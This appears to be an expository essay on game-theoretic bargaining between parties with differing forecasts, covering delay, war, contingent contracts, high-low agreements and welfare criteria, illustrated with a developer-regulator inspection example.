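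Two players have a dollar to divide. In each round, chance picks one of them to propose a split. If the other accepts, the game ends. If not, the dollar shrinks to a fraction δ of its value and play continues. The responder will accept anything at least as good as waiting, so the proposer can keep the value that waiting would have destroyed. A player's prospects therefore depend on how often it expects to propose, and the chance of proposing represents bargaining power of any kind.

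Each player has its own forecast of who will propose, and each knows the other's forecast. If player 1 gives itself a probability p₁ of proposing in some round and player 2 gives itself p₂, the level of optimism about that round is

y = p₁ + p₂ − 1

If the parties share a forecast, the probabilities they assign to their own chances of proposing add up to 1, and y is 0. If each is 75% sure of proposing, the probabilities add up to 1.5, and y is 0.5. If each is certain of proposing, y is 1, its maximum.

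Suppose there are two rounds, the discount factor δ is 0.6, and each player is certain that it will propose in round 2. The responder in the last round will accept any offer, since a refusal leaves both with nothing. Each player therefore expects to get the whole dollar in round 2, which is worth 60 cents in round 1. A deal in round 1 would have to give each of them at least 60 cents, or $1.20 in total, so they wait. This is much like the lawsuit, with the last round in place of the trial.

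In a four-round version of the game, each player is certain that it will make every remaining offer. The table works backwards from the last round and gives each round's amounts as shares of the dollar's size in that round.

| Round | What each player expects from waiting | Do they agree? | What the proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | yes | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | no, since 1.20 is more than there is | – |
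| 2 | 0.36 | yes | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.384 | yes | 0.616 |

In round 2, both players know that refusing an offer means losing two rounds, because they will not agree in round 3 either. Each will therefore accept 36 cents, which leaves the proposer 64. In round 1, each player is certain of being the round 2 proposer, but 64 cents a round later is worth only 38.4 cents now. The players disagree as much as before, but each expects to gain less from proposing, and their two claims total only 76.8 cents of the dollar, so they agree immediately.

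The general proof follows the same logic. Let S be the sum of what the two players expect to get, measured at the start of a round. It can exceed 1, because their forecasts conflict. They agree in a given round if δ times the next round's S is at most 1. When they do, the proposer gains 1 − δS(next) from making the offer, and each player counts on getting that gain with its own probability, so

S(now) = 1 + y × (1 − δS(next))

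Suppose the next round's S lies between 1 and 1/δ. Then the players agree now, and the proposer's gain is at most 1 − δ. Since y is between 0 and 1, this round's S lies between 1 and 2 − δ, and 2 − δ is never more than 1/δ. By the same reasoning, they would also agree in every earlier round.

The players may still be unable to agree for some rounds near the end, but S shrinks by the factor δ for each such round as one works backwards, which limits how many there can be. If the dollar loses 5% of its value each round, there are at most 13, and players who will stay optimistic through round 16 reach a deal in round 1. In general, agreement is immediate if optimism lasts long enough. Yildiz also proves this for optimism that fades, provided that y never falls by more than (1 − δ)/δ from one round to the next.

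These results show that, in at least one important kind of bargaining, the parties can reach a deal without sharing a forecast. The players have no common prior and know it, and neither persuades the other, but they still sign in the first round. Yildiz assumes that the players won't revise their forecasts as they see who gets to propose, and that each knows exactly what the other believes. He does not conclude that optimism is harmless.

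If beliefs are private, agreement can again be delayed. In one of his examples, player 1 is sure of making every offer. Player 2 probably agrees, but may instead be sure of making the offer in round 2. With δ at 0.6, a player 2 who believes this will reject anything less than 24 cents. If player 1 is more than 76% confident that player 2 doesn't believe this, he offers nothing, and a player 2 who does believe it refuses. Players whose beliefs are private also have a reason to feign optimism, because looking optimistic gets them better terms.

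### Deadlines

A deadline is the simplest exception, as the two-round game shows. Yildiz's survey gives a general condition that he and Alp Simsek proved in 2007. If the last round is k rounds away, the players will wait for it when their optimism about that round exceeds (1 − δᵏ)/δᵏ, the share of the dollar lost by waiting divided by the share left. Suppose each is 75% sure of proposing in the last round and the dollar loses 5% of its value each round. They will then wait if the deadline is at most seven rounds away, and a seven-round wait destroys 30% of the dollar.

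A deadline has this effect because the responder must accept whatever is offered when no time is left, so a disagreement about who will have more bargaining power at the deadline becomes a disagreement about who will get the whole dollar. The effect is stronger when bargaining power tends to last and weaker when the parties don't know exactly when the deadline will arrive.

The delay is wasteful even by the players' own forecasts. In the seven-round case, each expects 75% of a dollar that has shrunk to 70 cents, or about 52 cents. Suppose they agreed instead that whoever proposed in the next round would take everything. If each is also 75% sure of proposing then, each would expect 71 cents. Both would prefer this, but the game allows them to propose only fixed splits, and no fixed split gives both more than 52 cents. They fail to agree because their terms cannot depend on the event they disagree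 about. The litigants also had no fixed settlement that both would accept, but they had no cheaper way to bet on the ruling.

### Waiting for the other side to learn

Optimists also have a reason to wait if they expect events to prove them right. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) keeps the same game but lets the players learn from who gets to propose. Each player thinks the chance of being picked is the same in every round but does not know what that chance is. A player who believes its position is strong must also believe that the evidence will probably show this and that the other side will then accept worse terms, while the other side expects the opposite.

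Suppose each player starts out as if it had already watched ten rounds and been picked in eight of them. Each puts its own chance of being picked next at 80%, so optimism is 0.6. After each round, both add the result to their tallies, and their forecasts move closer together by an amount that does not depend on who was picked. Optimism after t rounds is 6/(10 + t), so it falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

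If the dollar loses 1% a round, working backwards through the game shows that the players agree in round 12, after a loss of about 10%. Both know this date from the start, but they can't settle in round 1 because they don't know what the terms will be in round 12, and each expects them to be favorable. By round 12 their forecasts still differ widely, with optimism at about 0.29, but neither expects to change the other's mind soon enough to justify waiting. Optimism would take hundreds more rounds to become small enough to rule out delay under every pattern of beliefs. The players therefore agree when their learning slows, long before their forecasts match.

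Yildiz estimates in a survey that delay may waste as much as 17% of the value. The delay shortens and eventually disappears as the players' initial beliefs become firmer, even if those beliefs are just as far apart, so stubborn parties may sign sooner than open-minded ones. The model also suggests that the promise of new evidence can slow a negotiation, which could affect parties waiting for an audit report or a new AI law.

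In a 2010 model by John Thanassoulis, a seller and a buyer disagree about whether a second buyer exists. If one turns up, the two buyers will bid the price up until the seller gets all the gains. As time passes and nobody turns up, both parties come to think a second buyer is less likely, and eventually they agree on a price. Making the seller more confident can end the delay, because a seller who is almost certain that another buyer exists will take so long to learn otherwise that the buyer gives in.

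Yasutora Watanabe applied a similar model to medical malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999. According to Yildiz's survey, the model predicts an average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, and the actual average was 7.4. Watanabe estimates that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96% on average and defendants put it at 30%, while the true frequency was about 50%. He inferred these forecasts from how the cases went, so their accuracy depends on the model. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the parties had to agree on the odds before they could settle.

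According to Yildiz, whether the parties have a reason to wait generally depends on when they will find out who was right. They do if they will find out soon and before they have to agree, but not if they will find out only when it no longer matters. For example, two players may disagree about the chance that talks will collapse after a refusal. Yildiz shows that this disagreement never delays a deal, however large it is, because if the talks collapse there is nothing left to bargain over.

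### Outside options and third parties

The immediate-agreement theorem applies to optimism about a player's share of a later agreement. It need not hold for optimism about what a player can get without the other's consent. Suppose δ is 0.6 and each player is certain that, from the next round on, it can walk away with 90% of what is left while the other would get nothing by walking away. Each then expects waiting to be worth 54 cents, so no split of the dollar now can satisfy both, however many rounds follow. The lawsuit is such a case, since a plaintiff can get a ruling without the defendant's agreement.

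Optimism about outside options does not always cause delay. In another of Yildiz's examples, only one player expects to have a good outside option. If the game is long enough, the bargaining ends at once, either with a deal or with that player taking the option.

More parties make agreement harder. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) extends the game to three or more players who must all accept an offer. In one example, three players have five rounds to divide a dollar, δ is 0.57, and each is certain of making every offer. As before, they cannot agree in the second-to-last round. In round 3, each of the two responders will settle for about 32 cents, so the proposer keeps only 35. Waiting for round 3 is therefore worth only 20 cents to each player in round 2, so the responders accept 20 cents each and the proposer keeps 60. Each player expects to be that proposer, and 60 cents in round 2 is worth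 34 cents in round 1. Three times 34 is more than a dollar, so they cannot agree in round 1. They sign in round 2, after losing 43% of the value.

With two players, this swing between small and large gains for the proposer dies out as one works backwards from the end, but with three or more it can keep growing. Rounds in which a deal is possible then alternate with rounds in which it is not, however long the game lasts. Ali proves that this requires δ times the level of optimism to be greater than 1. Two players can never be that optimistic, and three or more can be only if their estimates of their own chances of proposing add up to more than 2. He also finds that the loss shrinks to zero as the players make offers more and more often, so his result seems to matter most for negotiations with long gaps between meetings, such as treaty conferences. When the parties are optimistic, he finds,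 majority voting may waste less than unanimity.

Alberto Galasso found a case in which optimism about a third party's plans speeds up a deal. A firm is choosing between two neighboring cities for a factory. The factory is worth 1 to the city that gets it and, say, 0.8 to the neighbor, which pays nothing. The firm is talking to City 1, and both discount a delay by 10%. The firm puts the chance that it will come back to City 1 at 50%. If City 1 puts that chance at only 20%, it holds out because it expects to benefit from a factory next door for free. If City 1 puts it at 90%, which is further from the firm's forecast, it signs now, at least if it also expects an even chance of making the next offer.

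### Can mutual optimism cause war?

Political scientists have debated the same question about war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually start when two countries disagree about their relative strength. The arithmetic is similar to the lawsuit's. If each country is 80% sure of winning a disputed territory and war would cost each of them a tenth of its value, each wants at least 70% of the territory, so no division can satisfy both.

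In 2004, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam modeled two countries that bargain knowing they have different priors about which would eventually win a war fought to the end. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that explaining war this way is close to saying that nations fight because they like to. They ask what the difference in priors represents if it does not come from education, culture or experience. They also show that the same news can move two countries' beliefs further apart even if their priors are the same.

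In their example there are six equally likely states, and country A will win a war in states 1 and 2. Country A has learned that the state is 2, 5 or 6, and country B that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both give A a one-in-three chance of winning. Both then learn whether the state is 3. It is not, which A already knew, but B raises its estimate to one in two. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, replied that their own approach is useful for studying how rational countries might settle a disagreement during a war.

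If countries differ only in their information, the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem seems to apply to war. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* begins with a dice game in which two players each roll a die and see only their own roll. If both agree to play, the higher roll wins and each pays a small fee. The game unravels as Ann and Bob's bet did. If both play only with a 4 or better, a player with a 4 can at best tie and would still pay the fee, so that player declines. The same reasoning then rules out playing with a 5, and then with a 6, so nobody plays.

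They then prove the same result for countries. They assume a common prior, that war costs more than a settlement, that both sides can see when they are about to fight, and that either side can always choose the settlement instead. Suppose both choose war in some set of states. Averaged over those states, each side's chance of winning must be at least its expected share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares of the settlement. Adding the two conditions therefore gives 1 ≥ 1 + the two sides' costs of fighting, which is impossible.

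The proof still works if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, as long as they never rule out the true state. It doesn't work with different priors, and Fey and Ramsay accept that these may lead to war. They also show that any game in which players share a prior but mishandle information has an equivalent in which they handle it correctly but have different priors. So the theorem does not conflict with Smith and Stam's result. The disagreement is over whether different priors are a satisfactory final explanation.

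Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, criticize the assumption that either side can choose the settlement for both sides. Suppose two countries are equally strong and war would cost each a quarter of the prize, so each expects a net quarter from fighting. If the settlement on offer gives one country 80% and the other 20%, the country offered 20% would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because the other country can choose peace for both of them. Neither country has private information, so their beliefs don't explain the absence of war.

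They add that someone who turns down a bet leaves things as they were, while a country that turns down a war may still have to fight one. A gambler with good private information wants to hide it so that the other gambler will bet, but a country with a strong army wants its opponent to know about it and concede. A weak country also wants to look strong, so the opponent learns little from a threat unless it carries a real risk of war.

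Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right that Fey and Ramsay's assumption does not suit most crises. It doesn't suit many ordinary negotiations either. For example, a regulator can often go to court without the developer's consent. The theorem is more relevant to joint gambles, which both parties must agree to.

In a later draft, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) let either side start a war. They find that if war happens in such a model with a fixed settlement, it also happens in some states where the two sides are not both optimistic. They give an example in which war breaks out although neither side is optimistic. So optimism on both sides may accompany a war without being necessary for it.

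### A common prior does not guarantee a deal

Slantchev and Tarar's model of war shows that parties with the same prior can fail to agree even when there are deals both would prefer to war. One country, S, makes a single offer to another, D, which can accept it or fight. War costs each of them 10% of the prize. D is either strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. D knows which it is, but S knows only the probability of each. A strong D will accept any offer of at least 65% of the prize, and a weak D will accept any offer of at least 15%.

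Suppose there is a 65% chance that D is strong, and both countries know these odds. S can offer D 65% of the prize and keep 35% for certain. Or it can offer 15%, which leaves S with 85% if D is weak but leads to a war worth 15% to S if D is strong. The low offer gives S an average of 39.5%, so S makes it, and there is a 65% chance of war. Yet S puts D's chance of winning at 57.5%, so it would give up to 67.5% of the prize to avoid fighting. Any share for D between 65% and 67.5% would have been better than war for both S and a strong D, each by its own forecast.

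Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic here because it is confident enough to risk a low offer. Fey and Ramsay object that this definition concerns whether D will accept the offer, not how S would do in a war. The objection seems fair, since S thinks D is probably strong. But whether or not S counts as optimistic, its uncertainty about D is enough to cause a war even when the two share a prior.

The developer and the regulator can fail to reach a deal in a similar way. When both forecast a 40% chance of a breach, their contract zone runs from 50 to 70. If the developer knows whether it broke the rule but the regulator still has only the 40% forecast, an innocent developer needs a concession of 10 and a guilty one needs 110. If the regulator offers less than 110, only an innocent developer will accept, and the inspection will find nothing. If it offers 110 or more, both kinds will accept, but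 access is worth only 70 to it on average. So the regulator offers nothing. If there was a breach, the two miss a joint gain of 80, since access would have been worth 190 to the regulator and cost the developer 110.

In that example, what the developer knows would change the regulator's valuation. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, that deals can fail even when neither side's information affects what the deal is worth to the other. In their model, a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows its own value for the object but has only a probability distribution for the other's. Both distributions are common knowledge, and the two values are independent. If the ranges of possible values overlap and no outsider contributes money, no procedure that both would willingly join can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values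 the object more than the seller does.

In their uniform example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Ideally, the object would be sold whenever the buyer's value is higher, which is half the time, and the average gain would be 16.7, counting cases with no sale as zero. But the buyer has a reason to understate its value, and the seller has a reason to overstate its own. One way to remove both incentives is to charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. The seller then receives more than the buyer pays, and somebody else has to cover the difference. This subsidy would average 16.7, as much as the entire gain from trade, and no other procedure that always produces the right sales needs a smaller one.

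Without a subsidy, the best procedure allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Sales then happen 28% of the time instead of 50%, but the lost sales are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84% of the possible gains. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, also in 1983, that a simple procedure can do this well. Each side writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the equilibrium that achieves the 84%, a seller with a value of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a value of 60 bids about 48, so they don't trade, though both would have gained by trading at 50.

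## Contracts whose terms depend on what happens

In the bargaining models, many negotiations fail because the parties can agree only on fixed terms. A contingent contract instead ties payments or duties to an event that both sides can later observe. Parties who disagree about what will happen can then both prefer the same contract, each based on its own forecast.

### A side bet on the inspection

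Suppose the developer and the regulator agree on access in return for a concession of 42.5, and then add a side bet. The developer pays 4 if the inspection finds a breach and receives 1 if it doesn't.

| Party | Breach found | No breach found | Average at the developer's 5% | Average at the regulator's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | −4 | +1 | +0.75 | −1 |
| Regulator | +4 | −1 | −0.75 | +1 |

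The developer expects to gain 0.75 and the regulator expects to gain 1. The bet breaks even at a forecast of 20%, so any two parties with forecasts on opposite sides of 20% could make it. The payments differ by 5 between the two results and the forecasts differ by 35 points, so the parties' expected gains add up to 5 × 0.35 = 1.75. The odds determine how they divide that sum. Multiplying both payments by ten would raise their expected gains to 7.5 and 10. Since both value a gamble at its average payoff, only what each can afford to pay limits the stakes.

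The parties can include the bet in the deal itself. A concession of 43.5 if the inspection finds nothing and 38.5 if it finds a breach would have the same effect as a separate bet. The bonus in the inventor's licence works this way, making a bet on regulatory approval part of the price.

### The efficient-sharing rule

Parties who dislike risk will want to stop somewhere. The Norwegian actuary Karl Borch worked out the efficient stopping point in the early 1960s for insurers who agree on the probabilities, and the economist Robert Wilson extended the rule in 1968 to partners who each have their own. A contract between two parties is efficient if, for every outcome s,

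λ₁ · π₁(s) · u₁′(x₁(s)) = λ₂ · π₂(s) · u₂′(x₂(s))

- s is one of the outcomes the contract can depend on, such as "the inspection finds a breach".
- x₁(s) and x₂(s) are what the parties end up with in that outcome, and together they use up everything there is to share.
- π₁(s) and π₂(s) are the probabilities that the parties, each by its own forecast, put on the outcome.
- u₁′ and u₂′ are marginal utilities, meaning how much a party would value one more unit, given what it already has. For anyone who dislikes risk, this falls as the party gets richer.
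- λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that stay the same across all outcomes. They reflect how good a bargain each party struck.

To see why, suppose the equation fails. The developer would give up one unit if there is a breach to get as little as half a unit if there isn't, while the regulator would give up as much as two units if there is no breach to get one if there is. Both gain if the developer agrees to give the regulator one unit if there is a breach, and the regulator agrees to give the developer one unit if there isn't. Such trades remain available until both parties would exchange units between the two outcomes at the same rate, which is what the equation requires.

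If the parties have the same forecast, the probabilities cancel from the equation, so neither party's share should depend on the event when the total to divide is the same in every outcome. If their forecasts differ, each party should get more in the outcomes that it considers likelier than the other party does. But if neither of them minds risk, their marginal utilities are constant, so no contract satisfies the equation and the parties would bet everything they have.

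Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, solve the rule for two outcomes, a fixed total and parties whose dislike of risk doesn't depend on their wealth. Party 1 should receive more in one outcome than in the other by the amount

D = ln(odds₁ / odds₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

Here odds₁ and odds₂ are the parties' odds on the outcome in which party 1 gets more (a probability of 80% means odds of 4), ln is the natural logarithm, and a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly each party dislikes risk. The bet is larger when the parties disagree more and smaller when either party dislikes risk more.

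The rule applies to everything the parties have at stake, and if the inspection finds a breach, the developer already stands to lose 100 and the regulator to gain 200. Suppose each treats all these amounts like money and would pay about 1.2 to avoid an even gamble of winning or losing 10. By the rule, the regulator should then pay the developer about 99 more if the inspection finds a breach than if it doesn't. This insures the developer and runs in the opposite direction to the side bet. The side bet helps only if both parties mind risk much less, so that each would pay under about 0.4 to avoid the same gamble.

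### High-low agreements in court

Litigants sometimes write contracts of this kind. In 2004 a truck driver ran into the back of a pickup and injured its driver, Delbert Sanders. The defendants offered $500,000 and Sanders wanted $1.3 million. Before the verdict, the two sides signed a high-low agreement under which Sanders would get at least $300,000 and at most $1.5 million, whatever the jury decided. The jury awarded him $5.25 million, so the defendants paid $1.5 million.

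Such a contract might suit both of the optimistic litigants from the earlier example, whose forecasts are 80% and 40% and whose trial costs are 15 each. Suppose the stake is 1,000 and each would pay about 12 to avoid an even gamble of winning or losing 100. An ordinary trial is then so risky that both prefer any settlement from 515 to 695. By the formula, the efficient bet is a spread of about 358 between the floor and the ceiling. With a floor of 300 and a ceiling of 658, going to trial is equivalent to receiving a sure 541 for the plaintiff and to paying a sure 498 for the defendant. Both prefer this to settling at 520, and for any other settlement there is a floor and ceiling that both like better.

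So a high-low agreement can lead litigants to try a case they would otherwise have settled. The model also implies that litigants with the same forecast would never sign one, since they would settle for a fixed sum and save the legal costs.

Prescott and colleagues looked for these contracts in a national insurance company's files on claims that closed from 2004 to early 2009, and found 246. The average floor was about $44,000 and the average ceiling about $161,000. The parties still settled 147 of these cases. In the 99 that went to a jury or an arbitrator, about two-thirds of the payments fell between the floor and the ceiling, 15% were at the floor, and 15% were at the ceiling. As the model predicts, parties were more likely to discuss or sign a high-low agreement when a trial looked cheap and its result looked hard to predict. But the researchers could not observe anybody's forecasts,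 so the data can't show whether the parties were betting on the verdict or just feared an extreme one.

They see the same logic in some company mergers. When the bank First Union bid for BancFlorida in 1994, it offered 0.669 of its own shares for each BancFlorida share, but guaranteed that the package would be worth between $28 and $30. Within that range, shareholders who disagreed about First Union's prospects could bet on them. Prescott and Spier (2016) argue in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement* that lawyers should stop treating settlement and trial as the only two choices, since parties can agree on part of a dispute and leave the rest to a court.

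### Bets over whose wishes count

A contingent contract can also make each party's influence depend on what happens. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, who jointly acquire a machine that will act for both. They have different aims and beliefs about how the world works. John Harsanyi had shown that when the parties share their beliefs, the machine should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights.

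In Critch's counterexample, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. No fixed weights can produce this result. Depending on the weights, the robot either always splits the cake or always favors the same person, so at least one of the two expects no more than 20.

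Critch proved that an efficient policy for such a machine must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed. The sharing rule has the same structure because it depends on λ · π(s), a fixed weight times the party's own probability of the outcome.

Suppose the developer and the regulator jointly run a system that monitors training runs and must trade speed, which the developer wants, against scrutiny, which the regulator wants. The two parties start with equal weights, and the system observes the result of the inspection.

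| Result | Developer: weight × probability | Regulator: weight × probability | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach found | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.200 | 11% and 89% |
| No breach found | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.300 | 61% and 39% |

Each party expects, by its own forecast, an average weight of about 59%, so both prefer this to a fixed weight of 50%. The shifts add up over time, so if the parties made the same forecasts for five separate inspections and all five found nothing, the developer's weight would reach 91%.

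Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, restate the theorem and build a simple agent that behaves this way. Their proof uses an imaginary coin, weighted to match the parties' starting weights. If it lands heads, the world works as party 1 believes and only party 1's utility counts, and if it lands tails, the same is true of party 2. The best policy in this setup is also efficient for the real parties. The machine is not told how the coin landed, so it updates the probability of each result from what it observes, and those probabilities are the shifting weights. The winner gains influence because the parties agreed to that bet, so the gain is no evidence that the winner's aims are better.

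Critch lists several things the theorem leaves open. A policy that ignores one party also counts as efficient, so the parties must still bargain over the starting weights, and each must do better than it would without a deal. He assumes that the parties' posteriors are common knowledge and that neither wants to revise them further. If Alice knew that Bob had seen evidence she hadn't, she might prefer to trade for his information, perhaps by giving up some weight. The parties may also misstate their beliefs to get a better bargain. A party whose weight has fallen to 9% has a strong reason to demand new terms or switch the machine off, so the bet depends on the parties' ability to bind themselves.

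### Signing before the facts arrive

*Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yildiz 2002) examines how the freedom to write side bets affects delay when the bargainers are optimists. Two people own assets that will pay out on a fixed date. Public news about the payouts arrives before then, and the two disagree about what it will be. The payouts don't shrink during bargaining, but waiting reduces the gains from trade because each piece of news removes an uncertainty that they could have shared or bet on, and on the last day there is nothing left to trade.

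In one example, two people each own an asset, and each is practically certain that tomorrow's news will favor their own. Each person's utility is the square root of their money. If they can trade only shares of the assets for cash, they wait, because each expects to be in a stronger position tomorrow. Their expected utilities are then 4 and about 4.24. If they can sign a contract that gives everything to whichever of them the news favors, they do so at once, because each expects a utility of 4.5 from it.

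Yildiz proves this more generally. If the parties can share every risk in the assets and bet on every event they disagree about, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium, and nearly always the only one. He concludes that earlier explanations of delay by optimism, including his own, relied on the unstated assumption that side bets were impossible. The theorem also requires offers to expire quickly. If the other side can wait for the news before accepting, it will accept only if the news makes the offer favorable to it, and in his example the proposer responds by offering no trade at all.

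Nobody in that model has private information. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) studies parties who do, when that information becomes verifiable by the time they carry out the deal. For example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier are dividing future profits. Each knows whether its own parts will be old or new and thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's will be new. The profit is $12 million if the laptop maker's parts are old, $15 million if both firms' parts are new, and $9 million if the laptop maker's parts are new but the chip is old.

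If the two companies apply Nash's formula separately to each case, the supplier gets a third of the profit, so its earnings depend partly on the laptop maker's components. That is wasteful, because the supplier dislikes risk and the laptop maker doesn't mind it. The laptop maker could instead pay the supplier $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one, whatever the other components turn out to be. Myerson's version of Nash's solution for parties with private information gives these terms.

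De Clippel and colleagues then model the talks. Each side proposes a contract and chooses whether to insist on it, and insisting carries some risk that the talks collapse. As that risk shrinks, the efficient agreements the parties reach are those of Myerson's solution, under fairly mild conditions. The result also holds for parties with different priors. Contingent terms help because a party can propose a contract that the other side would accept whatever the facts turn out to be, so the other side has less reason to be suspicious of why it was proposed.

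Contingent terms can also make possible the deal that fell through when only the developer knew whether it had broken the rule. Suppose the concession is 111 if the inspection finds a breach and 11 if it doesn't. A guilty developer needs 110 and an innocent one needs 10, so both accept and gain 1. The regulator has a 40% chance of gaining 79 and a 60% chance of losing 21, so it expects to gain 19. (The theorem of de Clippel and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because they assume that a deal never leaves the parties worse off than no deal, and here access to an innocent developer's records leaves the two parties worse off by 20 in total.) The drawback is that the extra 100 conceded after a breach exactly cancels what the breach costs the developer, so the regulator learns the truth but gives up the deterrent.

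### What the event must be like

The contract has to name an event that both sides can observe, which may differ from what they disagree about. In the side bet, the parties disagree about whether there is a breach, but the payment depends on whether the inspection finds one. If the inspection finds only half of the breaches that exist, the regulator's forecast of a finding falls from 40% to 20%, and its expected gain from the bet falls from 1 to zero. In the sale that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, the buyer's private value never becomes observable, so no payment can depend on it.

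Neither side should be able to influence the event that the terms depend on. Litigants who are both pessimistic would, in theory, gain from a contract that pays the plaintiff more when the court awards less. Prescott and colleagues exclude these contracts because a plaintiff who had signed one might sabotage the case. The regulator has a similar problem if the forecasts are reversed, so that the developer puts the chance of the inspection finding a breach at 40% and the regulator puts it at 5%. No deal on fixed terms is then possible. If the regulator instead paid the developer 180 when the inspection found a breach and collected 10 when it didn't, the developer would expect to gain 16 and the regulator 0.5. But the developer would then have a reason to commit a breach, because it would receive 180 for a breach that costs it 100.

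The original side bet creates a safer incentive, since it makes a breach more expensive for the developer. But it also gives the developer 5 more to gain by hiding a breach, and the regulator 5 to gain by reading the rule strictly. Having an outside inspector decide whether a breach occurred would reduce both problems, provided neither party controls the inspector's pay.

These contracts also need someone to enforce them. Courts usually enforce high-low agreements, but they look harder at cases that involve several defendants or children, and most jurisdictions have restrictions or guidance, according to the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements*. One plaintiffs' attorney complained that such an agreement "reduces the whole concept of a judicial proceeding to a wager". Optimistic litigants would often like to raise the stakes above the court's own award, but contracts that do so may break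 gambling laws. Even a well-drafted bet can fail if one party has private information about the event, as the developer probably does about its own training runs.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The most serious objection to these contracts is that, although the parties will sign them, their agreement is not a good thing. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) challenges the rule that society should prefer one option to another if everybody does. The rule applies even when people agree for reasons that contradict each other, and Mongin calls such agreement spurious. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning, which is the case that political scientists argue over.

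Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps fruit with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, two people bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two-thirds, and the other thinks it is one-third. The same equations describe both trades. But the people swapping fruit can both be right about what they like, whereas the chance that oil will cost more than $100 cannot be both two-thirds and one-third.

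They don't object to every deal between people who disagree. In their example, a computer scientist is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but can't bear the risk of investing $1 million of her own. A financier who thinks the chance is only 30%, and who doesn't mind risk, puts up the money in return for half of the $10 million profit the start-up will make if it succeeds. If he came to share her 90% estimate, both would still want the deal, so it doesn't depend on the disagreement.

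Their test therefore requires that everyone involved prefer the deal by their own forecast, and that some single forecast, which nobody has to hold, would make all of them prefer it. A pure bet only moves money between people whose starting position doesn't depend on the event. It always fails the second requirement, because under any one forecast the average gains add up to zero at most, so they can't all be positive.

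Here is how the developer and the regulator do, compared with having no deal or no bet:

| Terms | Developer gains if the shared forecast is | Regulator gains if the shared forecast is | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side bet alone | below 20% | above 20% | no |
| Access for 42.5 | below 32.5% | above 26.25% | yes |
| Access for 20 | below 10% | above 15% | no |
| Access for 42.5, plus the side bet | below 31.9% | above 26.1% | yes |

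The side bet fails the test, and the basic deal passes, for instance at a forecast of 30%. But a concession of 20 also fails, as does every other concession from 15 to 30, even though the contract zone runs from 15 to 70. Part of that zone therefore existed only because the parties disagreed. The test has a weakness, because the bet that fails alone passes when the parties bundle it with something useful (last row). If the odds are fair for a 30% forecast, they could add a bet of any size and the deal would still pass.

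Gilboa and colleagues point out another weakness in their own test. Because it accepts any forecast, a deal can pass if it would make all the parties rich in an outcome they all consider impossible.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, judge a deal using only forecasts that lie between those of the parties, and they require the judgment to hold under all of these forecasts. Their example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Wilson was 90% sure that it didn't. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow. Each expected to gain $35, but the bet would leave them $50 poorer in total whoever won.

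By this standard, the developer's side bet is harmless if it costs nothing to write and wasteful otherwise, because the payments don't add up to more than zero under any forecast. The parties would still spend up to 1.75 between them to draft it. The standard can't be used to judge the basic deal, because access creates value for the pair under the regulator's forecast and destroys it under the developer's.

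One reply takes up Morris's comparison with tastes and treats probabilities only as a way to describe what people choose. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but answer that people consult experts about probabilities and not about which fruit to like. Their answer seems right for breaches of a rule, where an inspection can show that someone's forecast was poor.

Another reply is that adults who know they disagree are entitled to back their own judgment. Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that their approach is paternalistic, but they intend it for cases where there is evidence that somebody's beliefs are distorted, rather than for honest differences in priors. Gilboa and colleagues don't accept the reply, and they say it is weakest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. A regulator spends public money and a developer's managers spend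 shareholders' money, so neither can rely heavily on this reply.

A bet may also produce useful information. In a variation on the pillow story, Wilson suspects that the filling is poisonous, and finding out by cutting the pillow open might be worth more than the pillow. Traders who disagree also have more reason to gather information that others can use.

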